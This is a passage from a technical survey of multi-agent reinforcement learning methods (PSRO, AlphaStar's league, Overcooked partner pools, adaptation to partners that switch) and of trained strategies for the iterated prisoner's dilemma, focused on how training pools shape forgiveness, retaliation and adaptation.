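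Even in the cooperative outcome, agents don't learn to forgive, because no partner ever defects against an agent that cooperates, as in the earlier pool without mistakes. Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all earn 60 when the whole mixture is tit-for-tat, so PSRO can't rank them by payoff. Keeping some always-defect players in the mixture doesn't help, because an agent that forgives one of them earns about 18 instead of 19.

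Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, make the same point with a small example. One player announces a direction, and the other earns a reward for choosing a different one. If the first player always announces "left", the second learns only what to do after "left", and anything it would do after "right" is consistent with a best response. Liu and colleagues were concerned that when one network represents all the policies, further training can alter these untrained reactions, so later policies learn against behavior that keeps changing. Their algorithm holds the old policies' behavior in place while new ones train, which keeps the untrained reactions stable but doesn't make them good.

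### Solvers for games with mixed motives

Liu and colleagues also explain that Nash equilibria are an awkward target outside two-player, purely competitive games because they are hard to compute and don't let players coordinate their choices. Drivers at a junction, for example, do better with a traffic light than if each decides independently whether to go. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a similar signal recommends a policy to each player, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. A standard optimization method can find such an equilibrium, even with many players.

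This leaves open which outcome the solver should choose. In the tit-for-tat example, another equilibrium of this kind has both players follow a shared coin toss, playing tit-for-tat on heads and always-defect on tails. A player who follows the coin toss earns 40 on average, while one who always plays tit-for-tat against a partner who follows it earns 39.5. Allowing signals therefore adds equilibria between the good one and the bad one.

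Some solvers aim directly at good joint outcomes. One maximizes the players' total payoff, and another uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. Both would choose tit-for-tat here. In a bargaining game called Sheriff, these two solvers reached much higher total payoffs than most others, according to *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023). However, no efficient general method is known for steering learning toward high-payoff equilibria, and *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2021) cites a proof that the problem is NP-hard in general. A solver can also choose only among the policies already in the table. In the run that began with always-cooperate, a solver that maximized total payoff would go back to always-cooperate, and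 the next best response would again be always-defect.

### Policies written as code

In a recent version of PSRO, a language model writes each new policy as a Python program. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model the rules of the game and either the opponents' code or a summary of it, then asked for a program that would beat the current mixture of opponents. In some variants, the model then revised the program based on its score.

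Hennes and colleagues tested the programs in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 rounds against 43 programs from past competitions. One measure subtracts an agent's worst loss to any of these opponents from its average winnings. On this measure, the best code-writing version scored 122.1, and standard PSRO with neural networks scored −532.1. A version that used a longer evolutionary search had the smallest worst-case loss, 25.2 against 37.7 for the top scorer, but it took less advantage of weak opponents, with average winnings of 50.5 against 159.8. In repeated poker, the evolutionary version did best, with 44.9 points against −45.0 for the neural networks.

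Both games are purely competitive, so these results don't show whether such programs would cooperate. But forgiveness would be easier to check in code, because a developer could read what a program does after an unexpected defection, even if no opponent in training ever defected. The language model would have to write code for that case or leave it to a general rule, and what it wrote might be based more on the many published discussions of tit-for-tat than on the training pool.

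### Population-based training and the AlphaStar league

PSRO adds policies one after another, whereas population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, develops many networks at once. At intervals it overwrites weak networks with copies of stronger ones and slightly changes the copies' settings, such as the learning rate. Jaderberg and colleagues later used it to train agents for Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game Quake III Arena, where the agents competed with one another and reached human level. The process also evolved the intermediate rewards that agents received for events during a match. This selection favors high-scoring networks, so any variety in the population is a by-product, and copying the winners tends to reduce it.

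DeepMind built variety into the design of AlphaStar, its 2019 system for playing StarCraft II, a war game in which each player controls one of three races and sees only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that self-play can go in circles in such a game when strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. An agent that trains only against its latest version may keep relearning what it has forgotten.

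They first trained networks to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. Then they trained a league of twelve learning agents for 44 days, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. They regularly added frozen copies of these agents to the league as opponents, creating almost 900 players in total.

| Agent | Trains against | Saves a copy | Returns to the imitation network |
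|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past exploiters and older main agents it can no longer beat | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their past versions while it is still losing badly | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | After every saved copy |
| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | One time in four |

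Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Both kinds of exploiter are there to make the main agents fix their weaknesses, so they don't have to be good all-round players.

When an agent trains against past players, the league doesn't choose among them evenly. The probability that agent A meets opponent B is

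f(chance that A beats B) / sum of f(chance that A beats C) over all candidates C.

The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favors opponents that A tends to lose to, more strongly as p rises. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f(x) = x(1 − x), which favors opponents of similar strength. The table below compares the two functions for three opponents, with p = 2 as an example.

| A's chance of winning | Even sampling | Favoring hard opponents | Favoring similar strength |
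|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

Vinyals and colleagues reasoned that an exploiter's strategy is effective but rare, so an agent that maximizes its average result over the league could ignore it with little effect on that average. Training more often against hard opponents comes closer to maximizing the agent's worst result.

They tested these choices in smaller experiments, with one race on one map. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. On the usual Elo scale, that 284-point lead over main agents alone means winning about 84% of games against them. Among the sampling methods, playing past versions evenly gave a rating of 1143, and favoring hard opponents (prioritized sampling) gave 1273. An equal mix of self-play and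 prioritized sampling gave 1540. Self-play alone rated almost as high, but its agents more often forgot how to beat their earlier versions.

The full system outranked 99.8% of ranked human players. It played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that this test did not directly measure whether people could learn to exploit it over repeated games. They stopped one round of testing early because players had identified its accounts after 50 games.

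Later work suggests this caution was justified. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents for a fighting game. League training and PSRO made them harder for a newly trained exploiter to beat, but people could still defeat them fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks well. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* aims to improve league training itself. It gives exploiters specific goals so that they find weaknesses more effectively, and adds a model of the opponent so that agents respond better during a game.

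### Variety without change

PSRO and leagues are limited in the same way as most training with varied partners, because an opponent usually keeps one policy for a whole episode. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) describes PSRO's mixture as a distribution from which each player draws a policy at the start of the episode. Most opponents in the AlphaStar league were frozen copies. Its current agents were still learning, and the machines running the games fetched new weights every ten seconds, so an opponent's policy may have drifted slightly during a game, though far less abruptly than a software update can change a policy.

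A fixed policy can change its behavior partway through an episode, as the turncoat does. PSRO can produce turncoats even if no one designs it to. Suppose every episode has exactly 100 rounds and the pool contains only tit-for-tat. The best response is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, when the partner can no longer retaliate. The best response to that new policy is to defect from round 99 onward. Each new policy starts defecting one round earlier, until one defects from the beginning.

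The resulting pool, like the earlier one in which nobody returns to cooperation after defecting, teaches immediate, permanent retaliation. A random ending prevents this sequence by removing the known last round, but it also removes the only source of unprovoked defections after long cooperation. Either way, the pool lacks partners that lapse and then return to cooperation, unless a developer adds them. Pools for cooperative tasks, covered in the next section, have a similar problem.

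### Robustness when there is no cooperation to lose

Most of the evidence for PSRO and leagues comes from purely competitive, or zero-sum, games. Players in these games have no joint benefit to lose, so an agent can treat every unexpected move as hostile without destroying any. In the prisoner's dilemma, always-defect has the best guaranteed result, at least 1 point a round. A method that looks for the best worst case would choose it and give up the 2 extra points a round from mutual cooperation. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) observes that benchmarks have covered mixed-motive games less systematically than purely cooperative or competitive ones.

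AlphaStar's sampling rule shows the difficulty, because in the prisoner's dilemma it could create the cycles it was meant to prevent. Winning has no clear meaning in this game, so suppose we replace the chance of winning with the agent's total as a fraction of the 60 points it would get from mutual cooperation. A tit-for-tat agent earns the full 60 with other tit-for-tat players, so f is zero and it stops meeting them. All its training games are now against always-defect, and it has no reason to keep cooperating. If it learns to defect, it scores lower with tit-for-tat players, and (with p = 1) they return to 47% of its games. Cooperating then earns more than defecting, so the cycle could start again.

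Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained agents with PSRO-style exploiters in both kinds of game. Their agent plays a series of 20-round matches and uses a learned rule to change its policy after each match. Six times, they trained a new exploiter that could see the agent's current policy, then trained the rule further against a mixture of opponents that included exploiters. To measure the effect, they trained a fresh exploiter and compared how it and a fixed reference strategy scored against the agent.

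In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, the exploiter's advantage fell from 0.376 to 0.144 points a round, falling in all ten runs. In the prisoner's dilemma it fell from 0.106 to 0.078, but in only three of five runs, so the change could easily be chance. The rules had also trained for 1,200 more steps by the second measurement, so exploiters may not explain the whole drop, even in matching pennies.

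Lee and colleagues' results for the game of chicken show how resistance to exploitation can hurt an agent. Two drivers head toward each other. If both swerve, each gets 3 points. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0. They compared a rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma with one trained on chicken. The first was almost impossible to exploit, with an exploiter's advantage of 0.020, compared with 0.885 for the second. But against an opponent that went straight, the first rule rarely swerved and earned only 0.11 points a round, while the second earned 0.98.

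### What exploiters would teach about forgiveness

The payoffs suggest that exploiters trained in a mixed-motive game would probably penalize forgiving agents, though this is not an experimental finding. In a pool where everyone plays tit-for-tat, always-cooperate earns just as much, so it can enter the pool unnoticed. Once it makes up more than about 2% of the mixture, a newcomer can earn more than 60 by testing its partners. The newcomer defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. If its partner cooperates in round 2, the newcomer defects from then on. If its partner retaliates, the newcomer cooperates in round 3 and then copies the partner's moves. This strategy earns about 98 against always-cooperate and 59 against tit-for-tat.

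An agent that later trains against this exploiter gets very different totals depending on how it responds to the first defection.

| Agent's response | Agent's total |
|---|---|
| Never retaliates | 2.9 |
| Forgives once, then defects for good after the next defection | 20.0 |
| Retaliates for good | 26.4 |
| Retaliates once, then returns to cooperation | 58.9 |

Immediate forgiveness does badly here, even with a limit. But permanent retaliation also earns less than half of what the agent could get, because this exploiter stops testing partners that retaliate. If the exploiter never returned to cooperation, permanent retaliation would be the best response. What exploiters do after the agent retaliates therefore determines whether they teach measured retaliation or retaliation at the slightest provocation.

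The agent may also forget the lesson after learning it. If every agent in the mixture retaliates, testing them with a defection slightly lowers the exploiter's reward, so its best response is to cooperate from the start. Defections then disappear from training, and nothing maintains the agent's response to them. A league helps by keeping old exploiters, but if it favors hard opponents, it rarely samples the exploiters that the agent already handles well.

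Lee and colleagues' agents did not become generally hostile. When two copies played the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and in 99.8% toward the end. However, in the exploiter phase, 30% of the agent's training partners were copies of itself, and in those games training rewarded each copy for the pair's average score. Against a simple learner, the same agent ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds while its opponent cooperated in 92.9%. Lee and colleagues did not measure how the agent responds when a previously cooperative partner defects once.

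*Learning to Contest* (2026) provides some evidence that training against exploiters teaches agents to push back. Its agents share a resource and can contest another agent's claim to it. They are scored on how much a defector can take, from 1 if it gets no more than a fair share to 6 if it meets no resistance. Agents trained only against a partner that always claims the resource scored between 1.90 and 2.24, while those trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51. But the defectors in this test were also trained to maximize their reward, and they gave way when an agent contested their claims. A defector that kept claiming regardless took more when competition for the resource was high.

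## Shared tasks with diverse partners, and with partners that switch

In a purely cooperative game, no player can gain at another's expense, but an agent still has to work out what its partner is doing and adapt to it. The usual test is Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They have to carry ingredients to a pot and, once the soup has cooked, fetch a dish, fill it and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players the same reward. The cooks can divide the work in many ways, and they can easily block each other's path.

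### Fictitious Co-Play

Fictitious Co-Play, the 2021 method from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random seed. Save a copy of each one before any training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. These 96 frozen copies are the pool.
2. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool, as a best response to all of them.

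As in Hanabi, agents from different seeds can settle on different conventions, such as whether to step left or right when two cooks meet head-on. The earlier copies provide different levels of skill, at no extra training cost. They turned out to be essential, as the average number of deliveries per episode shows:

| Test partner | Full pool | Fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
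| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Varying the partners' network size and memory made up for only part of the loss. For example, it raised deliveries from 4.7 to 7.0 when the partner was the imitation of human players.

The DeepMind researchers who developed Fictitious Co-Play then asked 114 people to each play 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent scored highest, and participants preferred these agents to all the alternatives. One alternative had trained with a model of human play, which requires recordings of people playing, while Fictitious Co-Play needed no such data. Its agents also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the others strongly favored one.

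This pool includes half-trained cooks that make mistakes throughout an episode but still contribute, a kind of partner that pools from response oracles tend to lack. An agent that gave up on such a partner after one mistake would score badly. But no partner in the pool cooks well for half an episode and then starts doing something else.

### PopGen and Cross-Environment Co-Play

Training with different random seeds doesn't always produce different partners. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 self-play agents in Overcooked and found that nearly all of them spent most of their effort fetching onions and putting them in the pot, and none served soup more than a negligible share of the time. In another game, two agents had to meet at one of four landmarks. Pools of four self-play agents covered only 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one of the five pools all four agents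 had settled on the same landmark.

PopGen therefore has a language model design the partners. The model writes more descriptions of playing styles than needed, selects the best, and writes a program to play each one. A second model checks whether the program's behavior during play matches the description, and a third suggests corrections. The finished programs become the frozen pool, and the new agent trains more often with the ones it plays badly with.

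Teiletche and colleagues tested the resulting agents with partners they had scripted by hand, without showing the scripts to the language models. In Overcooked, for example, one partner only loaded the pot, and another only fetched dishes and served.

| Pool used in training | Average team reward | Reward with the worst partner |
|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 120.9 | 31.2 |
| CoMeDi, whose partners have clashing conventions | 86.3 | 11.2 |
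| Self-play agents | 63.4 | 0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 40.5 | 0 |
| MEP, which rewards partners for acting differently | 33.8 | 2.3 |

PopGen also had the highest average in the three other games. But the Overcooked results varied a lot between training runs, and the standard deviation of PopGen's worst-partner score (44.6) was larger than the score itself. Fictitious Co-Play was also at a disadvantage because its pool had only 12 partners, compared with 96 in the original work. Its self-play agents had barely learned to finish a soup, so short training may partly explain why they were so similar.

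The PopGen agent's behavior is more informative than the averages. It fetched 10.6 dishes and loaded 0.2 onions per episode with a partner that loaded and started the pot, but fetched 0.4 dishes and loaded 5.2 onions with one that only fetched dishes and served. The variety of the pool mattered. When Teiletche and colleagues kept the pool at eight partners but gave it only one or two distinct styles, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more styles, the worst results improved markedly. Teiletche and colleagues have not yet tested the agents with people.

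Cross-Environment Co-Play varies both the partner and the kitchen in the game Overcooked. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers on coordination with new partners in Overcooked, nearly all of which train and test agents in the same kitchens. They trained each self-play partner across computer-generated kitchens and saved copies from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new agent with this pool of partners in ever-changing kitchens. The agent also had to predict the state of the game one step later, which depends on the partner's next move, so the task pushes the network to keep track of its partner.

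The agent scored higher than five alternatives, including Fictitious Co-Play, in tests with 73 people on two kitchens it had never seen. The other population methods had trained on those kitchens. Participants rated the agent the most adaptable and the least frustrating. By one measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, its training partners were no more varied than those of other methods. They scored 0.30, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for CoMeDi. The changing kitchens and the prediction task therefore probably explain more of the improvement than partner variety does.

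Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that the agent estimates its partner's skill. A simple classifier could predict from the network's internal activity whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy, and it became more accurate as the episode went on. The agent also acted differently depending on the partner's skill. In one situation where two pots each needed more onions, it put its onion in the nearer pot if its partner was skilled, but walked to the fuller pot if its partner was unskilled, to make sure that at least one soup got cooked.

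### Agents that treat every partner alike

Training with a varied pool of partners gives an agent a reason to adapt, but the agent may not learn to. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* argues that an agent trained as the best response to a whole pool can end up with a "static, generalist policy" that does reasonably well with everyone. To adapt, an agent must learn several strategies and remember what its partner has done, which is much harder than learning one compromise strategy.

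A small signaling game from the same paper shows how an agent can get stuck. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, using a code that differs from one Alice to another. Bob either guesses the number, scoring 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or passes and scores 0. He then learns the number.

Bob can score at least 12 with any Alice who uses one letter per number by passing the first time he sees each letter and afterwards guessing what it meant last time. But if the pool mixes all codes evenly and Bob has not yet learned to use his memory, he guesses right only a quarter of the time and loses half a point per guess on average. Passing every round is then his best option, and he may never discover anything better. In the experiment, a single best-response agent did about as well as a set of specialists when the pool was small, but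 fell behind as the pool grew.

The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*. Their method, PACE, rewards the agent during training for identifying its partner. They tested it in a version of Overcooked with nine recipes, where each partner handles only the ingredients for its favorite recipe. A wall hides part of the kitchen, so the agent has to walk around it to see what the partner is doing there, and it gets no reward just for looking.

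A second part of the network estimates the probability that the agent is playing with each partner in the pool, and the agent gets a bonus equal to the probability assigned to its actual partner. The bonus shrinks to zero by the end of training. Agents trained with the bonus completed the dish in 55.3% of episodes. Agents with the same network but no bonus completed it in 17.3%, because they learned never to look behind the wall. Both trained with the same pool, so a lack of variety in the pool can't explain the lower score.

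With the number of training partners fixed at 18, success also rose with their variety, from 19.3% when the partners covered two recipes to 55.3% when they covered all nine.

An agent can therefore be static for two reasons. Its training partners may all have needed the same help. In PopGen's tests of Fictitious Co-Play, for example, the agent never put an onion in the pot because its training partners had always done so. Or the partners may have differed, but training failed to find the adaptive policy, as happened without PACE's bonus. PopGen and Cross-Environment Co-Play show that a single best response can adapt with the right training.

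Another solution is to train several specialists. The theory-of-mind method sorts partners into groups whose members work well together, trains one agent for each group, and chooses among these agents during play by inferring what the partner intends. With full visibility, it matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens. Its advantage grew with the number of training partners.

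### Replacing the partner between episodes

Ma and colleagues tested what an agent does when its partner changes, which none of the results above show. They ran PACE for ten episodes and replaced the partner after the fifth without telling the agent.

| Agent | Partner | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | Unchanged | 0.553 |
| PACE | Replaced after five episodes | 0.435 |
| Plain network with memory | Replaced after five episodes | 0.120 |
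| Network trained to predict the partner | Replaced after five episodes | 0.116 |

PACE kept almost four fifths of its normal success rate. The two baselines lost little, but only because they had hardly adapted to any partner.

PACE's training partners never changed, so it had not learned to notice a replacement. Ma and colleagues added a rule by hand. After each episode, the agent clears its memory and starts exploring again if

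score < 0.8 × (best score so far) + 0.2 × (worst score so far).

If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a single failure after any success triggers the rule, because 0 is below 0.8. This starts a new investigation, not a punishment. The rule also misses some changes. If the agent has failed in every episode with its first partner, its score can't drop when a second partner arrives, so it keeps its useless memories. Both situations are probably common for an agent that fails almost half the time. Ma and colleagues did not report a run of PACE without the rule, so it is unclear how much of the recovery was due to it.

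CooT's network learned by imitating 36 agents, each of them the best response to a partner with particular habits. It uses the five most recent episodes to predict what the agent best suited to the current partner would do next. Each new episode replaces the oldest of the five.

The experiment in *CooT* used three kinds of partner. One avoided standing still, one favored standing still, and one avoided picking up dishes. After a few episodes with one partner, another took its place. The table gives the number of episodes the agent needed after the switch to match its score with the same new partner in runs without a switch.

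| First partner | Second partner | Episodes to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Still | 6 |
| Still | Active | 5 |
| Active | Avoids dishes | 6 |
| Avoids dishes | Active | 2 |
| Still | Avoids dishes | 2 |
| Avoids dishes | Still | 1 |

Recovery took 3.67 episodes on average. An agent that remembers five episodes has no memory of its old partner by the sixth episode with the new one. The three slowest recoveries took about that long, so the agent may have recovered only because the misleading evidence had left its memory. In the three fastest, it must have recovered while most of its memory still concerned the old partner, but this may be because the two partners' habits called for similar responses.

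A longer memory can hurt results even when the partner doesn't switch. CooT's results improved as the memory grew to five episodes and then got worse, probably because the agent changes its own play as it adapts, so the oldest episodes no longer show how the partner behaves.

No test has compared CooT and PACE with partners that switch. With unfamiliar partners that stayed the same, CooT earned an average of 68.8 points across five kitchens, and PACE earned 36.0. PACE did much better in its own study, where the test partners had the same nine favorite recipes as the training partners and differed mainly in how they moved. PACE identifies its partner from a known list, which helps less when the partner isn't on the list.

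People also rated CooT well. After playing eight rounds in a row with each of four agents, half of the 36 participants chose CooT as the best partner. Its adaptivity rating was only slightly higher than the runner-up's, at 3.1 against 2.9.

### Changes partway through an episode

A change within an episode is harder to handle, because the agent can't wait for a final score and may be in the middle of a joint task. In *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work mostly dealt with teammates that change during training or from one episode to the next. Their method, Fastap, prepares agents for sudden changes within an episode.

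Fastap first builds a varied set of teammates and sorts them into groups using a statistical rule called the Chinese restaurant process. Under this rule, a new teammate is more likely to join a large group than a small one but always has some chance of starting a new one, so nobody has to fix the number of groups in advance. The agents then train with these teammates and learn to recognize which group they are dealing with. After training, each agent must infer the group from its own observations. Fastap beat several other methods in a range of cooperative tasks, both with teammates that stayed the same and with teammates that changed.

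*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* presents TALENTS, an agent that keeps a probability for each type of partner. After every update, the fixed-share algorithm moves a small part of each type's probability to the other types, to stop the probabilities from becoming too extreme.

An agent that allows for switches can adapt to them much faster. Suppose there are two types, and each move is twice as likely under the partner's true type as under the other. After 50 moves, an ordinary Bayesian agent considers the true type 2⁵⁰ times as likely. If the partner then switches, the agent needs another 50 moves to get back to even odds. If 1% of each type's probability moves to the other after every update, neither type's probability falls much below 2%, and the agent favors the new type by the sixth move after the switch. A single odd move raises the wrong type's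 probability only from about 2% to 5%, so the agent doesn't overreact to a slip.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* describes a similar technique, in which beliefs drift back toward their starting values over time. With either technique, the programmer is in effect guessing how often partners change. The 1% in the example corresponds to the turncoat's chance of turning in the earlier prisoner's dilemma calculation.

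The newest pools don't provide practice with such changes. PopGen draws one partner at the start of each episode, and the partners in Cross-Environment Co-Play are frozen copies. CoMeDi includes a handover at a random moment while it builds its pool, but only to stop partners from failing on purpose with unfamiliar agents.

### Practice, resets and memory

These methods differ mainly in how old evidence loses its influence.

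| Approach | Example | What removes the old evidence | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for changes in training | Fastap | The network learns to discount it | Changes unlike those in training |
| Detect and reset | PACE | A rule clears the memory | False alarms and missed changes |
| Adapt from recent history | CooT | Old episodes drop out | Recovery can take as long as the memory lasts |
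| Keep every type possible | TALENTS | Probability moves between types | Partners that fit no known type |

Alice and Bob's game shows the benefits and drawbacks of a reset. Suppose Alice changes the meaning of all four letters after round 8, and every letter appears in both halves of the game. Bob would have scored 12 points without the change. If he keeps guessing the last meaning he saw, he gets each letter wrong once in the second half and ends with 4. If he clears his memory after his first wrong guess, he makes only that one mistake, passes while he relearns the other three letters, and ends with 7.

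But if Alice had only sent one wrong letter by accident, the reset would make Bob forget three letters whose meaning had not changed. He could avoid this by waiting for a second wrong guess before resetting, but then he would make one more mistake when the change is real. An agent in the prisoner's dilemma also has to decide whether its partner has slipped or changed lastingly, except that here nobody can exploit Bob's patience.

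Training on changes could in principle find the best compromise without a hand-written rule. But as with the networks that predicted zeros and ones, what the agent learns may not carry over to other patterns of change. An agent that had practiced only with complete replacements might treat every surprise as a sign of a new partner.

No published comparison tests all of these approaches on the same partner switches, so there is little basis for ranking them. Resetting is the easiest to add to an existing agent. CooT's experiment provides no evidence about changes within an episode, and PACE's rule reacts too late to them because it waits for the episode's score.

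### Why fast recovery is not evidence of restraint

Recovery times measure how quickly an agent notices a change and finds a new way to work with its partner. They can't show whether the agent would refrain from retaliating, because players who share one reward have no incentive to retaliate.

The prisoner's dilemma makes this easy to see. Suppose both players receive the average of their usual payoffs:

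| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 for each | 2.5 for each |
| **Agent defects** | 2.5 for each | 1 for each |

Cooperating now earns more whatever the partner does. If the partner defects in round 51 and the agent retaliates in round 52, the agent loses 1.5 points if the partner defects again and half a point if it doesn't. The agent also has no need to deter a partner that is pursuing the same reward. An agent trained on this game can therefore learn to always cooperate and pass any test of patience, but with the usual payoffs an exploiter could defect against it every round without retaliation.

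Even when partners share a reward, an agent can overreact to a change in its partner's behavior by withdrawing. One of PopGen's games is a stag hunt with a shared reward. After its partner has missed a few stags, an agent might chase rabbits for the rest of the episode, even if the partner is ready to hunt stags again. Researchers could test for this with a partner that fails for a while and then recovers. The PACE and CooT experiments replace one partner with another and don't include a partner that recovers.

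A method that works well in the kitchen can fail badly when the partners' interests conflict. Suppose a tit-for-tat agent used PACE's reset rule after every round of the prisoner's dilemma. It earns 3 points a round for fifty rounds, and then its partner starts to defect. The agent's score drops to 0, which is below the threshold of 2.4 (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0), so it clears its memory and cooperates, as tit-for-tat does with any new partner. The partner defects again, and the agent scores 0 and clears its memory again. This repeats for the rest of the game, with the agent earning nothing and the exploiter earning 5 points a round.

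## Prisoner's dilemma strategies trained against large libraries of opponents

Players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma often gain by retaliating, unlike cooks who share one reward. Some strategies trained for the game are small enough to read. If a strategy is a table with four entries, a reader can look up exactly what it does after a defection.

The opponents in this research come from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of prisoner's dilemma programs. Harper, Knight and colleagues trained strategies against more than 170 of these programs in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). The library includes always-defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, several levels of generous tit-for-tat, and programs that repeat a fixed cycle or move at random. Two others, Joss and Naive Prober, play tit-for-tat but defect unprovoked about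 one time in ten, so the pool has some partners that defect and then return to cooperation.

### Training for the highest average score

Harper and colleagues chose the form of each strategy, and training filled in the details. They used three main forms:

- A lookup table lists a move for each combination of past moves. The most successful one uses the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two, which makes 64 entries.
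- A finite-state machine is always in one of a few numbered states. Its current state and the opponent's last move determine its next move and its next state.
- A small neural network takes in 17 facts about the match, such as the round number and each side's total defections. Five nodes in its middle layer were enough for good results.

Some versions of the tables and machines give a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed move.

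Most of the training used an evolutionary algorithm. By default it plays 40 candidates against every opponent many times, keeps the ten with the highest average score, and fills the other places with altered and recombined copies. It repeats this for 500 generations. It scores candidates only on their matches with the library's programs, not on matches with copies of themselves.

Harper and colleagues then entered the trained strategies in a tournament of 176 strategies with 200 rounds per match, repeated 50,000 times. The trained strategies took the top eleven places. The 64-entry table came first with 2.955 points a round, close to the 3 points for steady mutual cooperation, while tit-for-tat never won. The trained strategies scored well partly because they had trained against many of the same programs.

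The top strategies never defected first. They cooperated with other strong strategies and quickly retaliated against weak ones. They avoided defecting first partly because the pool included harsh retaliators, such as grim trigger, that heavily punish it. Harper and colleagues suggest that these retaliators may also be why training didn't produce extortion.

### What one round of memory can do

The smallest table has one entry for each possible outcome of the last round. Harper and colleagues trained it with fixed moves and with probabilities. These are the resulting chances of cooperating:

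| Last round | Fixed moves | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 |
| Only the opponent defected | 0 | 0.52 |
| Only the strategy defected | 0 | 0 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0.12 |

The fixed version is grim trigger, since it cooperates only after mutual cooperation.

A table this small can't count defections, so it has to respond to the first one in fifty rounds exactly as it responds to the twentieth in a row. If it always forgave, always-defect would earn 5 points in every round, so it retaliates. Unlike tit-for-tat, grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. Resuming cooperation gains points with a partner that reciprocates, but only loses them against a program that moves at random or in a fixed cycle. The pool probably contains enough of these unresponsive programs to favor grim trigger.

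Choosing moves probabilistically partly makes up for the strategy's missing memory. It forgives a single defection about half the time, but three in a row only 14% of the time. If a tit-for-tat partner defects once by mistake, there is a 52% chance that both cooperate again in the next round. Otherwise they fall into mutual defection, and in each round the strategy has a 12% chance of trying to end it. On average, mutual cooperation returns about ten rounds after the mistake.

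The strategy loses little through this tolerance if the partner has really switched to permanent defection. The strategy then cooperates in about a fifth of the rounds and earns 0.8 points a round, instead of the 1 it would earn by always defecting. The partner earns about 1.8, well below the 3 it could get by cooperating, so it has no reason to keep defecting.

But the strategy exploits a partner that doesn't retaliate. If an unconditional cooperator defects once by mistake, the strategy has a 48% chance of defecting in reply. If it does, the partner then cooperates, the table's third entry applies, and the strategy defects again. It keeps defecting until the partner defects a second time. Training rewards this behavior because it earns 5 points a round.

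### Training with 5% of moves reversed

Harper and colleagues also trained some strategies in noisy matches, where each move had a 5% chance of being reversed. The table compares two of these with strategies of the same form trained without noise, showing points per round in tournaments with and without noise.

| Strategy | No noise in the tournament | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
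| Network, trained without noise | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| 16-state machine, trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| 16-state machine, trained without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| DBS, designed by hand | 2.857 | 2.573 |

Training with noise gained the network 0.124 points a round in noisy tournaments and lost it 0.048 in the others, so it is worthwhile if more than about 28% of matches are noisy. The figure for the machine is about 19%. These comparisons rest on one trained strategy of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck in training. A third strategy, a table of probabilities trained with noise, scored 2.371 in noisy tournaments, less than the network trained without noise. Harper and colleagues think two rounds of history are too few to distinguish probes, apologies and retaliation when moves can go wrong.

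The scores alone don't show that noise made the strategies more forgiving, but the number of matches in which each strategy outscored its opponent offers a clue. In noisy tournaments, the network trained without noise outscored its opponent in 138 of its 175 matches, while the one trained with noise did so in only 75. Grim trigger did so in 156, yet its average score wasn't among the top fifteen. The noise-trained network earned more while outscoring fewer opponents, as one would expect if it retaliated less.

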